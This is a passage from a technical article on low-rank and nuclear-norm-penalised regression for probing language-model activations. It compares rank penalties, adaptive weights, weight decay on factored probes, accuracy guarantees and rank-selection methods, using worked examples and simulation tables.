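If we raise τ to 16 in the example, the penalty removes the first coordinate and leaves a coefficient of 0.56 on the second. A rank-1 regression instead keeps the first coordinate and drops the second, because the first contributes 4² × 1 = 16 to the variance of the predictions and the second only 1² × 9 = 9.

The two methods give different results because the penalty acts on coefficients, and a low-variance direction needs large coefficients to have much effect on the predictions. In this example, the penalty removes a coordinate once τ reaches the coordinate's sum of squares times its coefficient. This product is 4 × 4 = 16 for the first coordinate and 36 × 1 = 36 for the second. The penalty therefore favours high-variance directions, as a ridge penalty does.

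The choice also depends on units. If we multiply the first activation coordinate by ten, its least-squares coefficient drops to 0.4 and its sum of squares rises to 400. The penalty now removes this coordinate only at τ = 160, so it removes the second coordinate first. The activations contain the same information, but the one-direction fit uses a different coordinate. As Recht and colleagues note, the nuclear norm depends on how we measure lengths in the input and output spaces, whereas rank does not.

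Standardising each dimension before the fit can change which directions remain in it, whereas rotating the activations does not. Multiplying all activations by the same number c has the same effect as dividing τ by c. The same τ therefore shrinks the fit by different amounts at two layers whose activations differ in scale.

Chen, Dong and Chan (2012) avoid this problem in *Reduced rank regression via adaptive nuclear norm penalization* by penalising the singular values of the fitted values XB instead of those of B. Rescaling or mixing the activation dimensions then leaves the predictions unchanged, as in reduced-rank regression. Soft-thresholding the singular values of the least-squares predictions Ŷ gives the solution directly. In the example these singular values are 8 and 6, so the second coordinate is removed first as the penalty grows, as it is in reduced-rank regression.

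In general, penalising XB gives the coefficients B̂VWVᵀ, where V contains the same response directions as in reduced-rank regression and W is a diagonal matrix of shrinkage factors between 0 and 1. At a given rank, the activation directions that the responses share therefore span the same input subspace as in reduced-rank regression. The penalty can still improve predictions.

Penalising B is more useful than penalising XB when there are fewer tokens than activation dimensions. In that case, a penalty on XB usually just shrinks the raw responses, and many coefficient matrices give the same fit. A penalty on B favours coefficient matrices with a small nuclear norm.

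### Adaptive weights

Chen and colleagues also reduce the shrinkage of strong directions by giving each singular value its own weight. Their objective is

½‖Y − XB‖² + λ Σ wᵢdᵢ(XB)

where dᵢ(XB) is the i-th largest singular value of XB. They set wᵢ to dᵢ(Ŷ)^(−γ), so larger singular values get smaller weights, and γ = 0 gives every singular value the same weight. The solution subtracts λwᵢ from the i-th singular value of Ŷ and stops at zero.

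With orthonormal predictors, B̂ and Ŷ have the same singular values, so we can compare all the methods on the earlier example. In each row below, the penalty is just strong enough to remove the third direction:

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 10 | 6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Rank limit of 2 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear norm, τ = 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive, γ = 1, λ = 6.25 | 9.38 | 4.96 | 0 | 0 |
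| Adaptive, γ = 2, λ = 15.6 | 9.84 | 5.57 | 0 | 0 |

These weights make the penalty non-convex. Chen and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of singular values is convex only if the weights never decrease as the singular values get larger, but reducing the bias requires smaller weights on larger singular values. For example, suppose the larger singular value has a weight of 1 and the smaller a weight of 2. The diagonal matrices with entries (2, 1) and (1, 2) both have a penalty of 4, but their average has two singular values of 1.5 and a penalty of 4.5. A convex penalty could not be higher at the average than at both matrices. The formula still gives a global minimum, but only because the penalty is on XB. Chen and colleagues leave adaptive weights on B itself to future work.

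They compared the methods on simulated data with 100 samples, 25 predictors, 25 responses and a true rank of 10, tuning each method on a large validation set. The table shows prediction errors (100 times the mean squared error) for the weakest signal with strongly correlated predictors and for the strongest signal with weakly correlated ones, along with the average computing time:

| Method | Weak signal, strong correlation | Strong signal, weak correlation | Seconds |
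|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm of B | 7.8 | 17.7 | 17.5 |
| Rank penalty | 12.2 | 16.2 | 0.02 |
| Adaptive penalty on XB, γ = 2 | 9.9 | 16.0 | 0.15 |
| Rank penalty plus ridge | 8.1 | 16.0 | 3.9 |

The nuclear norm performed best when noise dominated and worst when the signal was strong. Adding ridge to the rank penalty gave nearly all of the nuclear norm's benefit in the noisy case, without its poor performance when the signal was strong. This combination also has an exact solution, so it seems the better default for most fits to activations.

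### Weight decay on a two-factor probe

A researcher can also apply a nuclear norm penalty by accident. Weight decay is the standard way to keep the weights of a neural network small, and in its simplest form it adds a multiple of their squared values to the training loss. On a probe with a single matrix B, this is ridge regression. But if the probe has two linear layers, so that B = UVᵀ, weight decay on U and V acts as a nuclear norm penalty on B, because

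‖B‖∗ = minimum of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) over all U and V with UVᵀ = B

The proof uses the singular value decomposition B = PDQᵀ. The nuclear norm is the trace of D, which equals the trace of PᵀUVᵀQ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ‖PᵀU‖ times ‖QᵀV‖. Because P and Q have perpendicular unit columns, multiplying by Pᵀ or Qᵀ cannot increase a matrix's norm, so the product is at most ‖U‖‖V‖. This is at most ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²), because (‖U‖ − ‖V‖)² cannot be negative. Choosing U = PD^(1/2) and V = QD^(1/2) makes every step an equality, so the minimum is the nuclear norm.

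The matrix with rows (3, 4), (6, 8) and (6, 8) has a nuclear norm of 15. It factors as UVᵀ, where U and V are column vectors with entries (1, 2, 2) and (3, 4). Their squared lengths are 9 and 25, and half the sum is 17. Multiplying U by about 1.29 and dividing V by the same number leaves the matrix unchanged but makes both squared lengths 15, so half their sum equals the nuclear norm.

In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) extend this result to the course of training. They prove that, for any differentiable loss, every local minimum of the objective with squared penalties on both factors gives a B that is a local minimum of the nuclear norm objective, among matrices whose rank the factors can reach. With squared error or logistic loss and factors at least as wide as the smaller of p and q, every local minimum is therefore global. They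 also show that the gap between the two objectives shrinks exponentially under idealised gradient descent, provided the factors stay bounded, so the effect begins well before training converges.

If the weight decay term is (λ/2)(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²) and the loss is half the squared error summed over tokens, then τ = λ. If the loss is averaged over n tokens instead, τ = nλ. Adding a second linear layer to a probe therefore changes the estimator even when the probe can still represent the same matrices B. If such a probe has low rank, the penalty may be part of the reason. Refitting with a single matrix and a ridge penalty would help check this.

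AdamW, a popular training algorithm, applies weight decay separately from the gradient of the loss, and Kobayashi and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for its stationary points only under simplifying assumptions. In their experiments, stronger decay with AdamW still lowered the rank of the matrix products inside attention heads. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the nuclear norms of these products almost equalled half the sum of their factors' squared entries. Some of the low-rank structure in how attention heads read from the residual stream may therefore be a by-product of weight decay.

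The equivalence also holds only for the single best fit, not for a Bayesian average over many fits. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) shows that independent Gaussian priors on the two factors act like a ridge penalty on small singular values of the product and like a nuclear norm penalty only on large ones.

### Computing costs

Chen and colleagues also timed the methods on data from 89 breast cancer patients. Predicting 641 gene-expression measurements from 76 DNA copy-number measurements took 2,190 seconds with the nuclear norm and 5.5 seconds with the rank penalty. The nuclear norm had the lowest cross-validated error, at 0.84 of the error of predicting zero, while the rank penalty found no signal. Rank penalty plus ridge reached 0.85 in 689 seconds. When predicting copy number from gene expression, the relative error was 0.69 with the nuclear norm and 0.59 with the rank penalty.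 The nuclear norm code ran in different software, so the times are only roughly comparable.

For activations, the gap in computation depends mainly on the number of responses. With p = 4,096 and q = 100, each pass of proximal gradient descent takes about 1.7 billion multiplications once XᵀX and XᵀY are in memory. A thousand passes take about twice as much computation as forming XᵀX for 50,000 tokens, which is feasible. For a map into a layer with 4,096 dimensions, each pass decomposes a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, using on the order of a trillion operations. A thousand passes take hundreds of times as much computation as a reduced-rank fit and give the solution for only one τ, whereas a single reduced-rank calculation gives the fit at every rank.

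Cai and colleagues reduce the computation by finding only the singular values above the threshold, which helps most when the solution has low rank. Training two factor matrices with weight decay requires no singular value decomposition.

### When convexity is still worth having

The exact formula for reduced-rank regression requires squared error, a Y with no missing entries and no constraint except the rank. If any of these fails, fitting under a rank limit is generally a non-convex problem in which an algorithm can stop at a poor local minimum. With a nuclear norm penalty instead of a rank limit, the problem remains convex as long as the loss and constraints are convex.

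Logistic loss, which suits probes for labelled concepts, is one such case, and proximal gradient descent needs only a different gradient in step 2 to handle it. *Nuclear penalized multinomial regression with an application to predicting at bat outcomes* (2017) uses this method to predict which of several outcomes a baseball play will have, and recommends starting with a step size of 0.1 and halving it whenever the objective would rise. *Tactics for Improving Least Squares Estimation* (2025) replaces the nuclear norm with a smooth approximation and reports fits more than 10 times faster than the 2017 method's software in one simulated setting and about 25 times faster in another.

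If annotators label each text for only some of the 100 concepts, some labels are missing. Least squares then uses different tokens for different concepts, so the Pythagoras argument no longer reduces the problem to approximating one matrix. Proximal gradient descent still works if the residual is set to zero wherever a label is missing.

Cai and colleagues developed their algorithm for a related problem, filling in the missing entries of a matrix without predictors. It recovered 30,000 by 30,000 matrices of rank about 10 from roughly 0.4% of their entries in 17 minutes on a desktop computer. The estimator in *Nuclear-Norm Penalization and Optimal Rates for Noisy Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Koltchinskii, Lounici and Tsybakov, 2010) needs only one round of soft thresholding if the observed entries are a uniform random sample. It fills the gaps with zeros and scales up the observed entries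 to compensate. Annotators who choose which concepts to label would violate the assumption of uniform sampling.

Convex penalties can also be combined. *Convex Latent Effect Logit Model via Sparse and Low-rank Decomposition* fits one set of coefficients with few non-zero rows and another with a small nuclear norm, and the thresholding step has an exact formula for each. In a probe, the low-rank part could represent directions that many concepts share, while the sparse part represents a few individually important inputs. This split would suit a layer with individually meaningful neurons better than it would suit the residual stream, where a rotation would change which rows are zero.

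## How accurate the fits are guaranteed to be

Scoring texts for a concept requires only a small prediction error, ‖XB̃ − XB‖², where B̃ is the fitted coefficient matrix and B the true one. Identifying which activation directions carry the concept requires a small coefficient error, ‖B̃ − B‖².

The variances of the activations link the two. Let v₁ be the largest variance along any direction in activation space and vₚ the smallest, so that the condition number is v₁/vₚ. Then

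n vₚ ‖B̃ − B‖² ≤ ‖XB̃ − XB‖² ≤ n v₁ ‖B̃ − B‖²

Bunea and colleagues ran a simulation with 20 samples, 25 responses and 100 predictors that varied in only 10 directions, so vₚ was zero. The true B had rank 5. When they tripled the true coefficients, the prediction error of their rank-penalised fit stayed at about 0.29 per entry of Y, while the coefficient error rose ninefold, from 0.039 to 0.35 per entry of B. The data contain no information about B in the other 90 directions, so the fit misses most of B no matter how well it predicts.

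### What a rank penalty guarantees

Least squares is the natural baseline. Its predictions are XB + PE, where P projects the errors E onto the column space of X. If the errors are independent with variance σ², the expected prediction error is σ² q rank(X), or σ² rank(X)/n per entry of Y. In the running example of 50,000 tokens, 4,096 activation dimensions and 100 concepts, with σ = 1, the error per entry is 0.082. This figure and all the prediction bounds below are for the tokens used in the fit. On new tokens, the error per entry would be about 0.089 if the activations were normally distributed.

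The rank-penalised fit minimises ‖Y − XB‖² + μ rank(B). For normal errors and a μ slightly above σ²(√q + √rank(X))², Bunea and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

‖XB̃ − XB‖² ≤ C · min over k of [ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ₖ₎ dⱼ(XB)² + σ² k (q + rank(X)) ]

where dⱼ(XB) is the j-th largest singular value of the signal and C is a constant that does not depend on the data. The sum is the signal lost by keeping only k directions, and the other term is the noise that k directions let in. Statisticians call this an oracle inequality, because the fit does about as well as if someone had revealed the best k in advance. The bound holds for any X, including one with redundant columns or fewer tokens than dimensions.

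The proof takes four steps:

1. The fit minimises the penalised error, so it does at least as well as any other matrix A. Substituting Y = XB + E and expanding the squares gives ‖XB̃ − XB‖² ≤ ‖XA − XB‖² + 2⟨E, XB̃ − XA⟩ + μ rank(A) − μ rank(B̃), where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results.
2. XB̃ − XA is a combination of the columns of X, so we can replace E with PE. Its rank is at most rank(B̃) + rank(A). The inner product is therefore at most d₁(PE) times the square root of that sum times ‖XB̃ − XA‖.
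3. The inequality 2xy ≤ x²/a + ay² splits this product into a fraction of the prediction error, which moves to the left-hand side, and a multiple of d₁(PE)² times the two ranks. If μ is large enough, the term −μ rank(B̃) cancels the part that depends on the rank of the fit.
4. Choosing A so that XA is the best rank-k approximation to XB leaves exactly the lost signal in the bound.

The largest singular value of the projected noise, d₁(PE), has an expected value of at most σ(√q + √rank(X)), which is 10 + 64 = 74 in the running example. The least squares fit includes all of PE, whose expected squared size is 409,600. A fit with five directions includes noise from at most five singular values, with a total squared size of at most about 5 × 74² = 27,380.

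Part of this noise is unavoidable for a rank-5 fit. If B is zero, the fit's prediction error equals the sum of the five largest squared singular values of PE. *Low rank Multivariate regression* (2010) proves that the expected value of this sum is at least about 5 times the larger of q and rank(X), or 20,480 here.

### From the bound to a number

The noise term for rank 5 is 5 × (100 + 4,096) = 20,980, or about 0.004 per entry, compared with 0.082 for least squares. Including the best constant available from Bunea and colleagues' proof raises the guaranteed error to about 0.064, so most of the advantage over least squares disappears. If we know the rank is 5 and fit with that limit, steps 1 and 2 alone give a bound of 8 × 27,380, or 0.044 per entry.

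The true error is probably much closer to 0.004. In another of their simulations, with 100 samples, 25 predictors, 25 responses, unit noise and a true rank of 10, the prediction error was 0.163 per entry when the signal was strong. A rank-10 matrix of this size has 10 × (25 + 25 − 10) = 400 free parameters, and dividing by the 2,500 response values gives 0.160. The guaranteed bound, with the best constant, is about 4.7. Counting parameters predicted the error far better than the theorem did, but the theorem is useful for showing how the error scales with each quantity.

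With 50,000 tokens, the difference between 0.082 for least squares and 0.004 for rank 5 is modest, because noise in the responses adds 1 to the squared error of any method. With 5,000 tokens, the two figures rise to 0.82 and 0.042. A rank limit therefore helps prediction most when the tokens barely outnumber the activation dimensions.

According to the bound, a direction is also worth keeping, despite the noise it adds, if its squared singular value in XB exceeds roughly 5,476. Spread over 100 concepts and 50,000 tokens, this is a variance of about 0.001 per entry, in units where the noise has variance 1. If the direction matters for a single concept, it must contribute a variance of about 0.11 to that concept. A rank-penalised probe could therefore discard a direction that would have been useful to a separate probe for that concept.

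Several of the assumptions are easy to relax. The theorem still holds when the relation between activations and responses is nonlinear, if XB stands for the projection of the expected responses onto the column space of X. The errors need not be normal if their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, although the constants change. When σ² is unknown, Bunea and colleagues estimate it from the least-squares residuals, which requires more tokens than rank(X). According to the review *High-dimensional regression with unknown variance* (2011), a criterion by Giraud achieves the best possible rate without estimating the variance or knowing the rank.

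The guarantee holds for any X only when every response is observed for every token. *Rank penalized estimators for high-dimensional matrices* (Klopp, 2011) extends the rank penalty to settings where only some entries or combinations of entries are observed. Its theorem for those settings requires that any change in the coefficient matrix would, on average, change the observations. For a regression with a fixed X and complete responses, Klopp's estimator is the same as Bunea and colleagues', and the guarantee no longer needs this condition.

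### Where the condition number enters

For the nuclear norm penalty, Bunea and colleagues prove a similar bound with one extra factor:

‖XB̃ − XB‖² ≤ C · min over k of [ Σⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ₖ₎ dⱼ(XB)² + (v₁/vₚ) σ² k (q + rank(X)) ]

The condition number now multiplies the noise term. The theorem also requires vₚ to be positive, so it does not cover fits with fewer tokens than activation dimensions.

The two variances enter at different points in the proof. The penalty strength τ must be at least d₁(XᵀE) to control the noise. Multiplying by Xᵀ amplifies noise in high-variance directions, so the theorem sets τ slightly above σ√(n v₁)(√q + √rank(X)). The penalty acts on the coefficients, and relating coefficient error to prediction error introduces a factor of 1/(n vₚ). The noise term is therefore proportional to τ²/(n vₚ), which contains the ratio v₁/vₚ.

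Giraud (2011), in *A pseudo-RIP for multivariate regression*, shows that directions in which the activations do not vary at all are harmless. Removing the part of B̃ that lies in those directions leaves the predictions unchanged and lowers the nuclear norm, so the fit never uses them. The smallest positive variance can then take the place of vₚ, which allows more dimensions than tokens. The noise term in this version is slightly more than

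6 (v₁/vₚ) (√q + √rank(X))² σ² k

and the lost signal has a constant of exactly 1. For the running example with rank 5, this comes to 0.033 per entry if all directions have equal variance. With a condition number above about 2.5, the guarantee is weaker than the 0.082 that least squares achieves. With a condition number of a million it is about 33,000, which is useless as a guarantee.

Bunea and colleagues also show, with no condition on X, that the prediction error of the nuclear norm fit is at most 4τ‖B‖∗ for a suitable τ. Per entry, this bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many tokens, whereas the bound with the condition number shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Koltchinskii and colleagues prove bounds of both types for a more general model.

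This slower bound is not useful in the running example either. Suppose v₁ is 1 and B has five equal singular values. Least squares has a smaller expected error than the bound if those values are above 1.24, and predicting zero for every token does if they are below 1.32. These ranges cover every possible value, so at least one of the two trivial methods always has a smaller expected error than the bound.

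### Guarantees for the coefficients

Negahban and Wainwright bound the coefficient error of the nuclear norm fit when the activations are independent draws from a normal distribution. Here v₁ and vₚ are the largest and smallest variances of that distribution. For a B of rank r, with high probability,

‖B̃ − B‖² ≤ C · σ² (v₁/vₚ²) · r(p + q)/n

Bunea and colleagues' theorem for a fixed X gives the same scaling. Dividing the rank penalty's prediction bound by n vₚ gives σ² r(p + q)/(n vₚ), a milder dependence.

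If every direction has variance 1, then r(p + q)/n is 0.42 in the running example, compared with about 8.2 for least squares. If v₁ is still 1 but vₚ is 0.01, the nuclear norm's figure rises to about 4,200 and the rank penalty's to 42, while the expected error of least squares is at most 820. As before, the figures for the nuclear norm and rank penalty omit constants. Following the constants through Negahban and Wainwright's proof gives a C of about 41 million, so their result is informative only about scaling.

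They state the result for any n of at least p, using a lemma that the smallest variance in the sample is at least a ninth of vₚ. This bound is too high when n is close to p. Standard results on random matrices show that the smallest sample variance is about (1 − √(p/n))² when all true variances are 1, so the lemma holds only if n is at least about 2.25p. The running example is well above this threshold, with 12 tokens per dimension.

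#### Restricted strong convexity

Negahban and Wainwright's general theorem rests on a condition called restricted strong convexity. Let Δ be the difference between a candidate matrix and the true B. In the regression model, the condition is that

‖XΔ‖²/(2n) ≥ c‖Δ‖²

for some c > 0 and every Δ in a restricted set. In other words, the squared error must curve upwards as the candidate moves away from B in any of these directions. If it were flat in one of them, the data could not distinguish B from matrices far away.

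The restriction is useful because the nuclear norm fit can make only some kinds of error. Let Δ″ be the part of Δ that uses only input and response directions perpendicular to those of B, and let Δ′ be the rest. If B has rank r, then Δ′ has rank at most 2r. If the penalty is also at least twice the noise level, the nuclear norm of Δ″ is at most three times that of Δ′, so the error is close to low rank. The curvature needs to hold only for matrices of this kind. With random measurements of a matrix, it can do so even when there are far fewer measurements than coefficients.

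For regression on activations, the restriction does not allow a larger c. Let u be the activation direction with the least variance and w a response direction that B uses, both of length one. The matrix uwᵀ is in the restricted set because its Δ″ is zero, and ‖Xuwᵀ‖² is n vₚ. So c can be at most vₚ/2, as it would be without the restriction. Giraud also notes that once B has positive rank, requiring the condition for low-rank matrices amounts to requiring it for all matrices.

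#### When B is only nearly low rank

Negahban and Wainwright also cover a B whose singular values fall gradually without reaching zero. They measure the decline with an exponent a between 0 and 1 and the sum R of the singular values, each raised to the power a. For a = 0, R is the rank, and for a = 1 it is the nuclear norm. The bound becomes

‖B̃ − B‖² ≤ C · R · [ σ² (v₁/vₚ²) · (p + q)/n ]^(1 − a/2)

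The proof treats singular values above a chosen threshold as the ones to estimate and those below it as lost signal. The best threshold falls as the sample size n grows, so the fit can recover more of the small singular values.

If B has singular values 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, then R stays bounded as the matrix grows for any a above 1/2. The error bound then shrinks almost as fast as n^(−3/4), compared with 1/n for exact low rank, so ten times as many tokens would reduce it by a factor of about 5.6 instead of 10. A guarantee for activations therefore doesn't require B to have exactly five non-zero singular values, but more data helps less when B is only approximately low rank.

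### Is the dependence on conditioning real?

The condition number might reflect a difficulty that all methods face, a weakness of the nuclear norm, or a loose proof. Minimax results address the first possibility by giving the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve.

Koltchinskii and colleagues prove that, for rank-r matrices and designs with roughly equal variances, every method has a worst-case prediction error of at least a constant times σ² r max(p, q). They construct a large family of rank-r matrices, at least 2^2,560 in the running example. Any two make noticeably different predictions, but the data they generate are too similar for any method to reliably identify the right matrix. Since max(p, q) is at least half of p + q, the rank penalty achieves this rate up to a constant factor.

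Unequal variances do not change the rate for prediction, however large the condition number. The set of possible rank-r predictions stays the same when the columns of X are replaced with orthonormal columns that span the same space, as long as the coefficients can be arbitrarily large. The equal-variance result then applies to the new columns, so the extra factor must come from the nuclear norm or from the proof.

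#### Bias that the nuclear norm cannot avoid

Bellec (2018), in *The noise barrier and the large signal bias of the Lasso*, shows that the nuclear norm itself is responsible. The large-signal bias is the largest value, over all matrices A that predict differently from B, of

τ(‖B‖∗ − ‖A‖∗) / ‖XB − XA‖

When the signal XB is strong enough, the expected value of ‖XB̃ − XB‖ is at least this large, up to a factor as close to 1 as we like. Intuitively, the bias is large when a small change in the predictions greatly reduces the penalty.

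Suppose B has rank 1 and acts only on the direction with variance vₚ. Setting A to zero gives a bias of at least τ/√(n vₚ). Squaring this and substituting the theorem's τ gives (v₁/vₚ)σ²(√q + √rank(X))², which matches the upper bound up to constants. With that τ, any bound that holds for every B must therefore include the condition number.

The earlier nuclear norm example shows the same effect. Its two coordinates had variances 1 and 9 over four tokens, and a penalty of τ = 8 shrank their coefficients by 2 and about 0.22. The resulting prediction errors are 4 × 2² = 16 and 36 × 0.22² ≈ 1.8, a ratio of 9, the condition number. The squared errors in the coefficients are 4 and about 0.05, a ratio of 81, or 9². This is why Negahban and Wainwright's coefficient bound contains the square of vₚ.

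A smaller τ reduces the bias but increases the error from noise. The total error ‖XB̃ − XB‖ is never below the largest value of ⟨E, XU⟩ − τ‖U‖∗ over all matrices U with ‖XU‖ at most 1, which Bellec calls the noise barrier. With τ = 0 the barrier equals ‖PE‖, the error of least squares. For designs with nearly equal variances, Bellec proves that if τ is less than a certain fraction of the noise level, the nuclear norm fit does no better than least squares, up to a constant. Choosing τ from the data does not avoid the trade-off, because both lower bounds still hold if the average τ stays above some positive value. The bias then depends on that average.

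Minimax bounds cannot reveal this loss of accuracy because they apply to all methods, including the rank penalty, which avoids it. Penalising the singular values of XB instead of those of B also avoids it, since the problem then reduces to one with orthonormal predictors and a condition number of 1. Chen and colleagues prove prediction bounds for their adaptive version of the penalty on XB.

#### When the worst case does not occur

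The ratio v₁/vₚ can still overstate the problem, because the theorem sets τ from v₁ alone, as though every direction had the largest variance. Suppose that one of the 4,096 directions has variance 100 and the rest have variance 1. The formula sets τ/√n to 10 × 74 = 740. The noise that τ has to exceed is only between about 100 and 125 on the same scale, because the large direction contributes 10 × √100 = 100 and the others at most 74. If τ were set to that level instead, the noise term would be about 3 times its value for equal variances, although the condition number is 100. A few unusually large activation dimensions would therefore do less harm than the theorem's bound implies. This does not apply to very small variances, which increase the bias directly.

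The bias also depends on where B lies. If a low-variance direction contributes little to the responses, shrinking its coefficient to zero loses only that small contribution. The simulations of Bunea and colleagues with 25 predictors and 25 responses are closer to this situation, because their random B spreads over all directions. The table gives 100 times the mean squared error per entry, with both penalties tuned on a large validation set. Correlation between neighbouring predictors was 0.1 or 0.9:

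| Signal | Correlation | Prediction, rank penalty | Prediction, nuclear norm | Coefficients, rank penalty | Coefficients, nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Weak | 0.9 | 16.3 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Strong | 0.1 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Strong | 0.9 | 16.8 | 18.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |

The nuclear norm penalty predicts better when the correlation between predictors is 0.9 than when it is 0.1, whether the signal is weak or strong, even though a correlation of 0.9 gives the predictors a condition number of over 200. The theorem's worst case requires a strong signal concentrated in low-variance directions, which this B lacks. Whether the worst case applies to a probe for labelled concepts therefore depends on whether the concepts lie in such directions.

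The coefficient errors follow the theory more closely. They are about four to seven times as large at the higher correlation for both methods, even where the prediction error hardly changes. No choice of penalty removes this problem without further assumptions about B. Even if we knew that a concept depends on a single activation direction with variance v, and had to estimate only its weight, the least-squares estimate would have variance σ²/(n v). With 50,000 tokens, unit noise and v equal to one millionth, its standard error is about 4.5, compared with 0.0045 for a direction with variance 1. A true weight of 1 in the low-variance direction would be undetectable, and setting it to zero would raise the mean squared prediction error by only one millionth.

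## Estimating the rank and the shared directions

To claim that 100 concepts share five directions in a model's activations, we have to estimate both the number of directions and the subspace they span. The number is easier because we can estimate it from the fitted values, whereas the subspace lies in activation space, where low-variance directions make coefficients hard to estimate.

### Counting singular values above the noise

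Let dₖ be the k-th largest singular value of Ŷ, the least-squares predictions. Allowing a k-th direction lowers the squared error by dₖ² and adds μ to the rank penalty, so the penalised fit includes that direction only if dₖ² is at least μ. Bunea and colleagues prove that the rank of the fit is the number of singular values of Ŷ at or above √μ.

√μ must exceed the noise level σ(√q + √rank(X)), which is 74 in the running example, to keep noise from being counted as structure. A fitted direction therefore has to explain a total variance across the 100 responses of at least about 0.11 times the noise variance of a single response. The singular values of the signal XB grow like √n, while the noise level stays at 74 once the tokens outnumber the activation dimensions. The variance a direction must explain thus falls in proportion to 1/n, from 1.1 times the noise variance of a single response with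 5,000 tokens to 0.0055 times with a million.

This is why the count estimates an effective rank. Suppose that the activations have variance 1 in every direction and that B has rank 100, with singular values 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to 1/10,000. With 50,000 tokens, only one singular value of XB exceeds 74. With a million tokens three do, and with ten million six do. Comparing ranks between two layers or two models therefore requires equal numbers of tokens and similar noise levels.

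Noise can move any singular value by up to 74, so to guarantee the correct rank, Bunea and colleagues require the weakest real direction to have a singular value in XB above 2√μ. With √μ set 10% above the noise level, that direction must account for more than 0.53 units of variance, and the probability of selecting a wrong rank is then below one in a billion.

Much weaker directions can also pass the threshold, because noise adds to their singular values. For normal errors and a few real directions, random matrix theory gives a fitted squared singular value of about (d² + 4,096)(d² + 100)/d² for a real direction with singular value d. This exceeds the threshold of 74² once d is above about 25, or only 0.013 units of variance. But near that point the fitted direction is almost unrelated to the real one, so the fit can find the correct number of directions without locating them.

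### Why the best nuclear norm fit has the wrong rank

Bunea and colleagues ran simulations with a true rank of 10 in 12 settings. The nuclear norm penalty, tuned for prediction, gave the wrong rank in every run, with median ranks from 12 to 20 across the settings. The rank penalty, tuned the same way, found the true rank in every run in seven settings, but its median rank fell to 6 in the hardest setting. In their simulation with a true rank of 5 and predictors that varied in only 10 directions, the median nuclear norm fit used all 10.

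The best τ for prediction is a compromise between removing noise and preserving real directions, so Bunea and colleagues select the rank in a separate step. They multiply the fitted coefficients B̃ by XᵀX, count the singular values of the result above 2τ, and run a reduced-rank regression with that rank. This works because, at the optimal fit, the product of Xᵀ and the residuals has no singular value above τ. If τ also exceeds the largest singular value of XᵀE, then each singular value of XᵀXB̃ is within 2τ of the corresponding singular value of XᵀXB. Singular values that are zero for XᵀXB are therefore at most 2τ for XᵀXB̃, and those above 4τ remain above 2τ. In all 12 settings with a true rank of 10, the corrected method's success rate was within 15 percentage points of the rank penalty's.

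The correction is less attractive for activations. Suppose the largest variance of the activations is 1 and the weakest real direction depends on an activation direction with variance v. In the running example, the theorem then requires that real direction to explain about 1.75/v units of variance, which is 1.75 units if v is 1 and 175 if v is 0.01. The rank penalty requires about half a unit in both cases.

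#### An extra condition for the uncorrected fit

Lee, Sun and Taylor (2013), in *On model selection consistency of regularized M-estimators*, give conditions under which the nuclear norm fit has the right rank without correction. They assume restricted strong convexity and a form of irrepresentability, which limits how strongly the relevant and irrelevant parts of the problem can be correlated. Bach proved a version in 2008 that holds only as the sample size goes to infinity.

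For the model Y = XB + E, the assumption means that if we regress the activation coordinates outside the input subspace on those inside it, all singular values of the slope matrix are below 1. If the covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) and B uses only the first coordinate, the slope is 4/5 and the assumption holds. But if B uses only a coordinate with variance 1 that has a correlation of 0.5 with another of variance 100, the slope is 5 and the assumption fails. Concepts in low-variance directions are therefore the most likely to violate it.

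The assumption is sufficient, but probably stronger than this model needs. If Y contained no errors, the nuclear norm fit could not have a higher rank than B, however correlated the activations were. Any part of the fit that predicted a combination of responses outside those used by B would raise both the squared error and the penalty.

The required sample size is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the activations are uncorrelated with variance 1, the noise level is 1, and the smallest of the five singular values of B is 1. The formula of Lee and colleagues then requires about 10 billion tokens, while the rank penalty's guarantee requires about 22,000. If the smallest activation variance is 0.01 instead of 1, the 10 billion figure rises by a factor of 100 million. The nuclear norm may well find the right rank with far less data, but this theorem does not guarantee it at any realistic scale.

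### Selecting a rank when the noise level is unknown

The threshold √μ depends on σ, which the least-squares residuals cannot reveal when the fit reproduces Y exactly. Bing and Wegkamp (2017), in *Adaptive Estimation of the Rank of the Coefficient Matrix*, do without σ by choosing the k that minimises

‖Y − Ŷₖ‖² / (nq − λk)

where Ŷₖ is the best rank-k approximation to Ŷ. Near the true rank, this ratio is itself an estimate of the noise variance. The selected rank is the number of singular values dₖ of Ŷ whose square is at least λ times the ratio at k, so the threshold adjusts to the data.

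If λ exceeds 2(√q + √rank(X))², then with high probability the selected rank does not exceed the true rank. This starting value can miss weak directions, so Bing and Wegkamp repeat the selection with a smaller λ. Each direction found raises the lower bound on the true rank, which allows a smaller λ that is still unlikely to overestimate the rank. They prove that the selected rank never falls from one round to the next and, with high probability, never exceeds the true rank. All rounds use the same singular value decomposition, so repeating the selection adds little computation.

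In the running example, the first round is guaranteed to find all five directions if each explains at least about 0.64 units of variance. If σ is known, the requirement drops to 0.44 before any safety margin. The method is more useful when tokens are scarce. With 4,096 tokens and a full-rank X, least squares leaves no residuals for estimating σ², but the ratio can still be used to compare ranks up to 37.

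In their simulations, no single multiple of the noise level also worked as the fixed threshold for every true rank from 0 to 20. Giraud's criterion achieves the best possible rate for prediction without requiring σ², but it failed to recover the true rank in another of their examples, so a method that selects a good rank for prediction may not find the true one.

### The best rank for estimating coefficients

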